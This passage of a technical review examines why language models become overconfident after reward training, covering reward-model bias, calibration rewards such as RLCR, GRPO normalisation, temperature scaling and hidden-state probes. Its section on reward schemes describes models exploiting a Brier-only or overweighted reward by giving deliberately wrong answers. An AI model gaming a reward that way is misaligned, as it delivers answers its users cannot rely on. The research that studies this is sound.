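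The finding that RLHF did little further harm is a weaker objection. The model had already lost some calibration before RLHF, and a large KL penalty would have limited any further change. The result shows that a stage of reward training can have little effect, but it leaves open whether longer training that starts from a calibrated model would do harm.

### Reward models that prefer high confidence

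A model can become overconfident in what it states simply because the reward favors overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in RLHF reward models.

The first experiment used two released pairs of models. One pair was a version of Llama 3 8B before and after training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF, and the other was Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. In both pairs, the fine-tuned model used a wide range of ratings before it was trained on preferences and gave mostly high ones afterwards.

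To find out why, the researchers took pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, from RewardBench, a test of reward models. They attached a line with a randomly chosen confidence rating, high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and checked which response the reward model scored higher. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and the Tulu 2 DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward.

| Test | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
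|---|---|---|
| Same preferred response, high or low rating: chose high | 97% | 60% |
| Same rejected response, high or low rating: chose high | 87% | 59% |
| Original pair, no ratings: chose preferred response | 92% | 75% |
| Original pair, low rating on preferred and high on rejected: chose preferred | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM gave the higher score to the more confident version of a bad response in 87% of cases. When the confidence ratings were misleading, its accuracy fell from 92% to 41%, which is worse than choosing at random. A policy that maximised this reward would learn to state high confidence regardless of how likely its answers were to be correct.

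This bias is a fault in the reward, and it would remain even if the policy's answer probabilities didn't sharpen. The link to released models is indirect, since ordinary RLHF prompts rarely ask for a numerical confidence rating. The bias would have to act through other signs of confidence in the responses and then carry over to ratings, and the RewardBench test didn't examine that step.

If the fault lies in the reward, changing the reward should help even though training still maximises it. In one of two changes they tried, Leng and colleagues trained the reward model further to prefer high confidence ratings on good responses and low ones on bad responses. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, ECE was 6.44 points lower and accuracy 2.73 points higher than with standard PPO.

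The other change removes the stated confidence s from the response before scoring it, and then adjusts the score r by

2 · (r − running average) · (s − 0.5)

A response that scores above average earns more by stating high confidence, and one that scores below average earns more by stating low confidence. This corrects the direction of the incentive, but the adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that expects to score only slightly above average does best by stating 100% rather than an intermediate confidence.

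### Rewards for calibrated statements

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which favours honest percentages by using the reward described earlier, the sum of correctness and a negative Brier score. They started from Qwen2.5-7B before any post-training and used a modified GRPO with no KL penalty.

One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Another set used 15,000 math problems. The researchers tested each model on the kind of task it was trained on and on other benchmarks, always measuring the confidence it stated.

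| Training | Accuracy, own task | ECE, own task | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, HotpotQA comparison | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR, HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Base model, math comparison | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Correctness reward, math | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
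| RLCR, math | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training with only a correctness reward lowered ECE on the training task and raised it on the others. The model trained on HotpotQA had an error rate of 37%, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as expected if it stated near-total confidence in every answer. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the base model's only because it was right more often. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed, so the higher ECE reflects greater overconfidence. The correctness reward never scored a stated percentage, so this overconfidence must have spread from some other effect of training.

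RLCR reduced ECE on every task with little loss of accuracy. On tasks it was not trained on, its ECE was still above 0.2, so the effect of the incentive to report confidence honestly carried over only in part. Damani and colleagues also asked the model for several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence it gave to each distinct answer. When only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. It stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on other benchmarks.

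RLCR also asks the model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a percentage, which could have improved calibration by itself. Leaving out that discussion at test time raised ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only on correctness to write such a discussion lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

A short stage of SFT before RLCR improved calibration further but showed the risks of narrow data. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 math solutions with discussions of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. After RLCR, ECE fell to 0.08 on math and 0.18 on other tasks, but accuracy on those other tasks dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

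### Whether accuracy and calibration pull against each other

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* gives a less favourable picture of RLCR and offers a theorem to explain it. Let R be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the model's confidence in that response. The model's average confidence is c, and a proper loss ℓ compares c with its accuracy. The theorem considers the direction of change that raises accuracy fastest and the direction that improves calibration fastest, and multiplies them together:

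⟨∇ accuracy, ∇ calibration⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ)

The product is positive if the two directions agree and negative if they conflict. It uses the Fisher metric, which measures the size of a change by how much it alters the model's distribution. In an overconfident model, raising c raises the loss, so ∂ℓ/∂c is positive. The covariance is positive if correct responses tend to receive higher confidence. When both are positive, the product is negative, and the researchers conclude that a reward combining the two goals must trade one against the other.

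The algebra is right, but its analysis of how to improve calibration holds accuracy fixed. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with 90% confidence in its correct responses and 80% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points above its accuracy. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to correct ones raises average confidence by 0.1 points, the effect treated as harm in the theorem. It also raises accuracy by a full point, so the gap shrinks to 25.1 points.

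This holds for any overconfident model of this kind. Moving probability towards correct responses can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, because confidence lies between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that becoming more accurate makes an overconfident model less calibrated. In the same paper, ECE fell under GRPO, which is evidence that greater accuracy doesn't have to worsen calibration.

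The theorem also does not describe the Brier term in RLCR. If a model states 90% confidence for every answer, this term is −0.01 for a correct answer and −0.81 for a wrong one, so it favours accuracy too. The term conflicts with accuracy when the model states low confidence. At 10%, it is −0.81 for a correct answer and −0.01 for a wrong one. RLCR's reward for correctness outweighs this difference, but a reward below 0.8 would not.

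The experiments do give some evidence of interference. The researchers' own method has the model write its reasoning and answer, then a confidence. The correctness reward updates only the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward updates only the tokens of the stated confidence. This second reward is

−| stated confidence − target |

where the target is a weighted average of whether this response was correct and how often the whole group of responses was. On the five math benchmarks, the method reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. When the researchers let both rewards update all tokens, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

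In the same tests, RLCR had an accuracy of 56.5% and an ECE of 0.139. Ordinary GRPO had an accuracy of 60.4%, or 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence. The second figure is the fairer comparison, and RLCR was about one point less accurate by that measure. RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks and less accurate on the two AIME competitions, which have 30 problems each.

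The decoupled reward uses an absolute difference, which is not a proper score when the target is a single right-or-wrong outcome. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 70% confidence earns −0.42 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.30. Training on individual outcomes alone still gave an ECE of 0.138. The model could have achieved this by stating confidences near 0% or 100% and usually choosing the right extreme, so a low ECE doesn't prove that a reward favours honest intermediate values.

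### When the reward makes wrong answers pay

The July 2026 study *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* varied the reward more widely. Under schemes that meet its conditions for an honest reward, given earlier, the model does best by answering as well as it can, while under other schemes it sometimes earns more by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on four datasets under both kinds of scheme. The table shows accuracy on questions grouped by difficulty.

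| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When trained on the Brier score alone, the model almost never gave a correct answer, as expected from the exploit described earlier. Adding an equally weighted reward for correctness prevented this, with a loss of at most about two points of accuracy in any difficulty group.

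Doubling the weight of the Brier score gives a deliberately wrong answer a higher expected reward than the model's best answer whenever the best answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%. On HotpotQA-Modified, the hard questions lost the largest share of their accuracy, as expected. The doubled Brier score cut accuracy by about half on the hard questions and by 15% on the easy ones. The log score cut it by about 90% on the hard questions and 68% on the easy ones.

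The BigMath results don't fit as well. The model answered only about a third of BigMath's hard problems correctly, so many should have fallen below the 50% threshold, yet doubling the Brier score in the reward barely reduced accuracy. On DeepMath, the same reward reduced accuracy to zero even on easy problems. Training may find the behaviour that maximizes a reward, but whether it did so varied greatly between these runs.

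Accuracy can also suffer under a reward that, in theory, is maximized by best effort and honest reporting of confidence. One such reward is c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. Training with it gave only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% when the reward depended only on correctness.

Across eight reward schemes, models tended to be more overconfident when the scheme punished overconfidence less severely compared with underconfidence. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, the scheme just described penalizes stating 90% by 0.130 and stating 50% by 0.047. The Brier score penalizes both by 0.04. The correctness-only reward produced the most overconfidence. The same tendency appeared in Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

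Nearly all of these schemes have the same optimum, an honest report. If training reached it, the shape of the penalty wouldn't matter. The trained models therefore differ because training falls short of the optimum, and explaining those differences requires considering how heavily each scheme penalizes each error, as well as which report is optimal.

### The algorithm as a separate cause

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) suggest in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO itself induces overconfidence when outcomes depend on chance. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could cause this even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

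Suppose a model forecasts events that happen 70% of the time. For each event, GRPO compares a forecast of 75% with one of 85%, using the negative Brier score as the reward.

| Outcome | Reward for 75% | Reward for 85% | Advantage of 75% | Advantage of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | −0.0625 | −0.0225 | −1 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | −0.5625 | −0.7225 | +1 | −1 |

The forecast of 85% gains 0.04 over the other forecast when the event happens and loses 0.16 when it doesn't. It loses 0.02 on average, so training on the plain reward would lower the forecast towards 70%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. The higher forecast then gains in 70% of the comparisons and loses the same amount in the other 30%, so training raises the forecast. For any event that is more likely than not, this continues towards 100%.

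The division in effect replaces a proper score with a reward for favouring the more likely outcome. An explanation based on training objectives can account for this only if "objective" means what the algorithm optimises, not the reward the researcher wrote down.

The effect is strongest when every response in a group is scored against the same outcome, as in forecasting. In question answering, a group usually contains both right and wrong answers, and the distortion is less regular. The decoupled method normalised its confidence reward within each group and still reduced ECE to 0.128.

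Normalisation also can't explain all the overconfidence that follows training on correctness. In the study of reward schemes, the models rewarded only for correctness were the most overconfident, even though the training didn't divide by the standard deviation.

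## Tests of whether calibrated information survives inside the model

Reward training could make a model overconfident in two ways. It may make the output probabilities too extreme while the model still distinguishes answers that are probably right from doubtful ones. Or it may remove that distinction, and then no adjustment of the outputs can restore it.

### Distortion and loss

Suppose a calibrated base model answers two equally common kinds of question and is right 60% of the time on the harder kind and 90% on the easier kind. The table compares it with two overconfident successors that give the same answers. The distorted model has the probabilities from the worked example at β = 1/3, and the other is 99% confident in every answer. The best correction replaces each confidence level with the model's accuracy at that level.

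| Model | Confidence, harder | Confidence, easier | ECE | AUROC | ECE after best correction | Brier score after best correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated base | 60% | 90% | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Distorted | 73% | 99% | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.165 |
| Information lost | 99% | 99% | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.188 |

The distortion keeps the probabilities in the same order, so a single correction restores the original values. When every answer gets 99% but only 75% are correct, the best correction is to report 75% every time, which is calibrated but no longer separates easier questions from harder ones.

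Both corrections bring ECE to zero, so a correction that lowers ECE doesn't show that information survived. AUROC and the corrected Brier score do distinguish these two models, but sharpening alone can lower AUROC when questions differ in how many plausible answers they have, as explained earlier. AUROC also depends on which answers are wrong, which post-training changes. If a model learns the answers to questions on which it used to be visibly unsure, the remaining errors are the ones that were harder to detect, so AUROC can fall even though the model has lost no information.

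### One temperature for a whole model

In what they called a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues repaired the calibration of an RLHF policy trained to be helpful and harmless. The policy's reliability diagrams had looked very poor. Setting the temperature to 2.5 brought the curves close to the diagonal on three different evaluations, without separate tuning for each.

The paper reports no AUROC for this policy. The corrected curves are still some evidence of ranking, because a model equally confident in everything would produce a single point instead of a curve. But the diagrams include every option of each question, so part of that ranking is among options within a question rather than between questions.

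The worked example at β = 1/3 produces the same number, since its tilt multiplies logits by 2.5 near 50%. Dividing the tilted logits by 2.5 gives the following result.

| Actual frequency | Tilted probability | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 69% |
| 80% | 96% | 78% |
| 90% | 99% | 86% |

Temperature scaling would therefore appear to largely repair a policy produced by this tilt, leaving slight underconfidence at high confidence levels. But this resemblance doesn't prove that the RLHF policy became overconfident in the same way. Its reward came from human preferences, not correctness, and a different β in the example would have given a different temperature. Temperature scaling also effectively corrected overconfident image classifiers, which had no reward training. To distinguish the tilt from a simple change of temperature, a researcher would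 have to detect errors of four or five percentage points at high confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues had one independent reason to compare RLHF to a lower sampling temperature. In tests of gender bias, earlier RLHF policies had scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature. The researchers also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

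Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that a single temperature was often not enough to calibrate a model. Their method adds a layer that uses the network's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the network computes next-token probabilities, to set a separate temperature for each token.

| Chat model and test | ECE, no correction | ECE, one temperature | ECE, adaptive temperature |
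|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

These results don't imply that the models had lost information. The researchers fitted the temperatures to general instructions with responses written by GPT-4, and few tokens in such text state an answer. A temperature that suits ordinary prose may be wrong for the answer letters on a multiple-choice test. The adaptive method's results also depended on its loss function, which pulls probabilities towards uniform wherever the model's prediction was wrong. With two more commonly used losses, the method's ECE for Llama 2 7B on MMLU was 0.149 and 0.226.

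Under the theory of sharpening, the right temperature also varies from question to question, even when the distortion follows one formula. For example, the tilt at β = 1/3 multiplies the log ratio between two evenly matched answers by 2.5, but when four answers have base probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it multiplies the log ratios between neighbouring answers by 1.4 to 2.0.

An adaptive temperature can also do more than undo a distortion, because the hidden state may contain information that the output probabilities lack. It can also worsen the Brier score. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the score was 0.200 with the adaptive temperature and 0.185 with a single one, although the ECEs were almost equal.

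### Ranking in chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether confidence ranks a model's correct answers above its wrong ones. They gave 14 chat models five sets of multiple-choice questions with two prompts each, and used the probability of the chosen letter as confidence. Most models were clearly overconfident. For the ten most accurate models, AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and prompt. More accurate models tended to have higher AUROCs (correlation 0.83), but their calibration errors were not reliably lower.

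Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts information about uncertainty without erasing it. Their results support a weaker claim, because they tested no base models. An AUROC above 0.5 shows that some information remains, but not how much there was before fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral 8x7B and SOLAR 10.7B each answered 67% to 69% of the questions correctly, but their AUROCs were 0.757, 0.616 and 0.599. Post-training may have removed more information from some of these models than from others, or their base models may already have differed.

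*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, compares Llama-70B before and after RLHF. RLHF generally worsened both the ECE of the model's probabilities and a measure the paper calls AUC. This AUC is the accuracy on the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff, and is different from AUROC. It rises with better ranking but also with higher accuracy, so a lower value doesn't by itself show that the ranking got worse.

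### Base models as calibrators

If post-training mainly stretches the probabilities, the base model's probabilities should indicate how far to shrink them. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method that needs no answer key. The researchers run both models on the same questions and choose the single temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

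The simple version makes the post-trained model underconfident because the two models sometimes choose different answers. Suppose the post-trained model chooses B, and the base model gives B only 20% of its probability among four options. No temperature can lower the post-trained model's top answer below 25%, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes all four options equally likely. The base model's 20% is also a poor estimate of how likely B is to be correct, since the post-trained model may have learned something new. Luo and colleagues therefore use only questions on which the models agree, and call the method disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA).

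Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, DACA lowered the average ECE of Gemma 3 12B's chat version from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting the temperature with correct answers lowered it only to 0.097, probably because each subject had few labelled questions. The base model doesn't have to be related to the model being calibrated. On medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 when DACA used the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B, and to about 0.08 with two smaller base models.

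DACA works even with unrelated models, so its success is limited evidence that calibrated information survives inside the post-trained model. The base model contributes only one number per set of questions, which in effect reflects how hard they are. Any ranking of the questions in the corrected probabilities comes from the post-trained model, and GPT-4o's corrected probabilities did contain some. If GPT-4o was overconfident throughout before correction, its ECE of 0.212 implies an accuracy of at most 79%. A constant forecast equal to that accuracy would have a Brier score of about 0.167, and the corrected probabilities scored better, at 0.148.

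Luo and colleagues also applied DACA to three successive versions of Llama 3.1 8B from the Allen Institute for AI, again on medical questions.

| Post-training so far | ECE | Brier score | ECE after DACA | Brier score after DACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 | 0.237 | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 | 0.054 | 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.060 | 0.212 |

DPO raised ECE by 10 points, and RLVR then barely changed it. Nakkiran and colleagues likewise found that, among the Zephyr versions of Mistral-7B, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model. After correction, the three Llama versions have practically the same Brier score, as expected if DPO changed the scale of the probabilities but not the information in them. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a small gain in accuracy could hide a small loss in ranking. The comparison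 omits the base model, so it can't show whether information was lost during SFT.

A follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows that a single temperature can work well when researchers fit it to labelled questions of the right kind. It lowered the chat models' ECE on MMLU from 0.108 to 0.015 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.167 to 0.023 for Qwen2.5 14B. The text used for fitting therefore probably explains part of the weak results for a single temperature in the adaptive-scaling study.

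### Confidence in words

A chat model might also preserve information in the confidence it states. Tian and colleagues measured confidence both by how often a model's most common answer appeared in ten samples and by the percentage the model wrote when asked for an answer and its probability together. The table gives their TriviaQA results, where "area" is the measure of accuracy across cutoffs described earlier.

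| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Area, sampled | Area, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in all four models. Asking for several possible answers, each with a probability, often improved calibration further. But Llama's stated percentages were worse for picking out reliable answers, even though their ECE was less than half as high. Better calibration is therefore weak evidence that stated confidence draws on more information.

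Newer open models mostly lack this advantage. In the 2025 study by Luo and colleagues, stated percentages had a higher ECE on MMLU than letter probabilities for three of four chat models, and a slightly lower one for the fourth, Llama 3 70B.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B almost always stated one of a few high confidence percentages on math problems, even when they were wrong. Fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 50%. Damani and colleagues saw the same in their model trained only on correctness, which stated confidence between 85% and 100% on every set of questions.

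Rewarding a model for accurate confidence doesn't necessarily make its confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which adds a Brier term to the correctness reward, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise. On two math benchmarks where accuracy differed by 39.1%, the trained model's average confidence differed by only 9.7%.

Their explanation is that training cannot reward a percentage the model never writes. If πᵢ is the probability of stating value i, uᵢ its expected reward and J the average reward, the slope for that value's logit is

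πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

Suppose a model's answers are right 60% of the time, but it states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 responses and 60% in the other one. Stating 60% has a higher expected Brier reward (−0.24 versus −0.36), but the gradient toward 60% is about 25 times smaller than if the model stated both values equally often. When Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to state a wide range of percentages, both calibration and ranking improved under all five reward methods tested. The model could learn to rank its answers better, so its flat AUROC under RLCR doesn't show that the necessary information was missing.

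### Reading the hidden states

Researchers can bypass the model's outputs with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and converts it to a probability that the model's answer is correct. They fit the weights on examples where they know whether the answer was correct, and leave the model unchanged.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the stated probabilities of a model that forecasts events. The two ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities. But the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093. Forecasts that the model put at 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those at 75% only 44%. Equal ranking with unequal calibration is the pattern expected from distortion. On one unfamiliar news source, the AUROC of the stated probabilities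 fell to 0.587.

In other reasoning models, the probe also ranks answers better than the stated confidence does. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a probe to hidden states at the point between a model's reasoning and its answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE on new TriviaQA questions was 0.015 with the probe and 0.178 with the stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, a factual test that the probe was not trained on, the ECE was 0.014 with the probe and 0.529 with the stated confidence, and the AUROC was 0.913 and 0.812 respectively. The hidden state therefore contained some information that the stated confidence left out.

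Xi and colleagues then replaced the confidence percentages in the model's responses with the probe's scores and fine-tuned the base version of the same model on the edited text. On unfamiliar tests, the fine-tuned model had an ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original reasoning model. When they fine-tuned on responses with the original percentages instead, the new model was almost as miscalibrated as the original. Both results fit the training-objective account, since a model trained with log loss learns to reproduce whatever confidence the training text contains.

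Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined the hidden state from which a model generates the digits of its confidence. They trained the model with a reward of 2p − p² for a correct answer stated with confidence p, and −p² for a wrong one. This reward is algebraically the same as the one in RLCR. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

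To see what had changed, Guo and colleagues used a logit lens, which applies the network's final output step to an earlier layer's hidden state. It shows roughly which token the network would produce if it stopped there. Before training, the layers converged on high digits for right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, many wrong answers led to low digits in the late layers, while the overall geometry of the hidden states had changed little. Guo and colleagues infer that the model already had a signal of correctness and that training improved how it put that signal into words. The small change in the hidden states makes this plausible, but the lens shows only which digits the model was about to write, not whether the earlier hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones.

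The 2026 study by Luo and colleagues comes closest to comparing a model's internals before and after post-training. They applied the logit lens to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and measured how far the two models' probabilities for the four answer letters diverged at each layer. When the models chose the same answer, the divergence stayed small at every layer, although the chat model ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, the divergence jumped at an intermediate layer.

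The researchers call the first pattern "confidence drift" and conclude that the decision process hardly changed. But their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can be small even when overconfidence is serious. It runs from 0 to 1, and the change from 70% to 89% in the worked example produces a divergence of only 0.04. The result does suggest that post-training alters some answers well before the output layer, so correcting the final probabilities can't recover everything the base model computed on those questions.

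*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared entropy neurons in the base and post-trained versions of several Llama and Mistral models. These neurons can widen or narrow the output distribution with little effect on which token is most probable. They were nearly identical in the two versions, so a change in their weights probably doesn't explain post-trained models' overconfidence, although post-training could still change how strongly they activate.

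### What a successful probe does not show

A probe's low ECE is weak evidence that the model it reads is calibrated. Researchers usually fit probes with log loss on labelled answers, and the probe learns the scale of its probabilities from those labels. The training-objective account therefore predicts that the probe will be calibrated on similar questions even if the model's own probabilities are not. When Xi and colleagues moved their TriviaQA probe to math problems, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. AUROC is better evidence that the hidden state contains information the output doesn't.

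The probe may also be measuring how hard a question is. Xi and colleagues took questions that Qwen3-14B answered correctly in some samples and wrongly in others, and checked whether the probe scored the correct samples higher. Its AUROC on this test was only 0.650, no better than that of counting how often each answer appeared. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

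Kadavath and colleagues trained base models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and a 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on TriviaQA. But the model might have learned only which questions are hard in general. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other model's, but the effect was small.

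Information found in a hidden state may play no part in the model's answer or the percentage it states, so researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs its probes with steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states to change the model's stated confidence.

In the self-prediction test of Nakkiran and colleagues, the low-rank adapter described earlier (a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed) predicts which answers a model will give, not whether they are right. They ran the test only on base models. After reward training, its results could be misleading, because a policy that gives one answer 99% of the time is easy to predict even if that answer is usually wrong.

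None of these studies fits the same kind of probe to one model before and after reward training, so none measures how much information the training removed. A high AUROC afterwards could even reflect information the model gained during reward training, because a correctness reward also teaches a model which answers are right. A direct test would give the base, fine-tuned and reward-trained versions the same questions with the same written answers, fit a separate probe to each version, and compare how well the probes predict which answers are correct. Holding the answers fixed would prevent a change in the model's accuracy from being mistaken for a change in what its hidden states contain.

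## Experiments that change the speaker

Log loss rewards a model for matching what people write, including the many things that aren't true. The best prediction also depends on who is writing. Researchers can therefore keep a model the same, or nearly the same, and change the speaker whose words it produces. If the training objectives fully explain a model's confidence, they should also explain how that confidence varies with the speaker.

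### Two kinds of writer

Suppose that 60% of the writers in some context are careful and answer correctly 90% of the time, while the other 40% are careless and answer correctly 30% of the time. The share of correct answers in the text is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

A model that can't tell who is writing minimises its expected log loss by giving the correct answer a probability of 0.66. If the prompt identifies the writer, the best probability is 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the writer. All three probabilities are calibrated to the text being predicted.

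A model can also lower its log loss by inferring who is writing. With two possible answers, the lowest expected loss is 0.641 when the writer is unknown and averages 0.439 when the writer is known. Earlier answers from the same writer are evidence of who it is. The probability that the model should give to the next answer being correct starts at 0.66, and it rises to 0.79 after one correct answer or falls to 0.41 after one wrong answer. After five correct answers it is 0.90, so the five solved examples at the start of many test prompts give evidence about the writer as well as showing the format.

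*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) tested this kind of inference on a small transformer trained on arithmetic equations from simulated writers. When the data included a group of similarly truthful writers, the model gave true answers a higher probability for more truthful writers. This held for new writers whom the model had seen use only some of the operations. Without such a group, the results varied widely. Log loss is enough to explain the pattern with the group, because a writer's record on one operation helps predict their answers on another.

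Even when log loss is at its minimum, these probabilities need not match how often the model's answer is true. If the writers make unrelated mistakes, the correct answer may be the most common one on every question. The model's top answer then has a probability of 66% but is right every time, so the model is underconfident by 34 points, much as base models are when they reason in steps. If the careless writers all share one misconception, the model responds to a prompt that identifies a careless writer by giving the wrong answer a probability of 70%, and its top answer is wrong every time.

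Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model reproducing the average of its writers can't outperform the best of them. In the example, its sampled answers are right 66% of the time, while a careful writer is right 90% of the time. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote, which can do better than any single writer. The researchers trained one model on chess games by players rated at most 1000 and another on games by players rated at most 1300. At a temperature close to zero, both models played at a level of about 1500. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players, which the researchers attribute to less diverse training data.

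Reward training also concentrates probability on the most likely answer. Where a model's uncertainty comes from scattered human errors, this would improve calibration as well as accuracy.

### The objection from human miscalibration

If log loss calibrates a model only to text, it is not obvious why base models should be calibrated about facts. Readers raised this objection in the comments on dynomight's (2023) blog post *Are language models good at making predictions?* The post reports GPT-4's stated probabilities for 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market. GPT-4 was overconfident, and events it gave an 80% chance happened only about 60–75% of the time.

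When the discussion turned to base models and log loss, the commenter Sune granted that sampled continuations of a story might be calibrated, but saw no reason why a number the model writes would be calibrated unless the forecasts in its training text were. Another commenter, justinpombrio, argued more generally that people are badly calibrated and a base model imitates people, so matching text well doesn't imply matching the world well.

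The objection is largely correct for written percentages, since the ones the base models gave on MMLU were poorly calibrated. The GPT-4 result that other commenters cited in reply concerns a different measure, the probabilities of answer letters.

The premise about people needs some qualification. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), participants on average thought 70% of their answers were right, only 4 points too high. Language models of comparable accuracy were far more overconfident. But when people were completely sure of an answer, they were about as overconfident as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

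Human overconfidence affects a model's answer probabilities less than the objection implies, because log loss depends on which answers people wrote, not on how sure they felt. If 700 of 1,000 writers answer A, the model minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 70%, even if every writer is certain.

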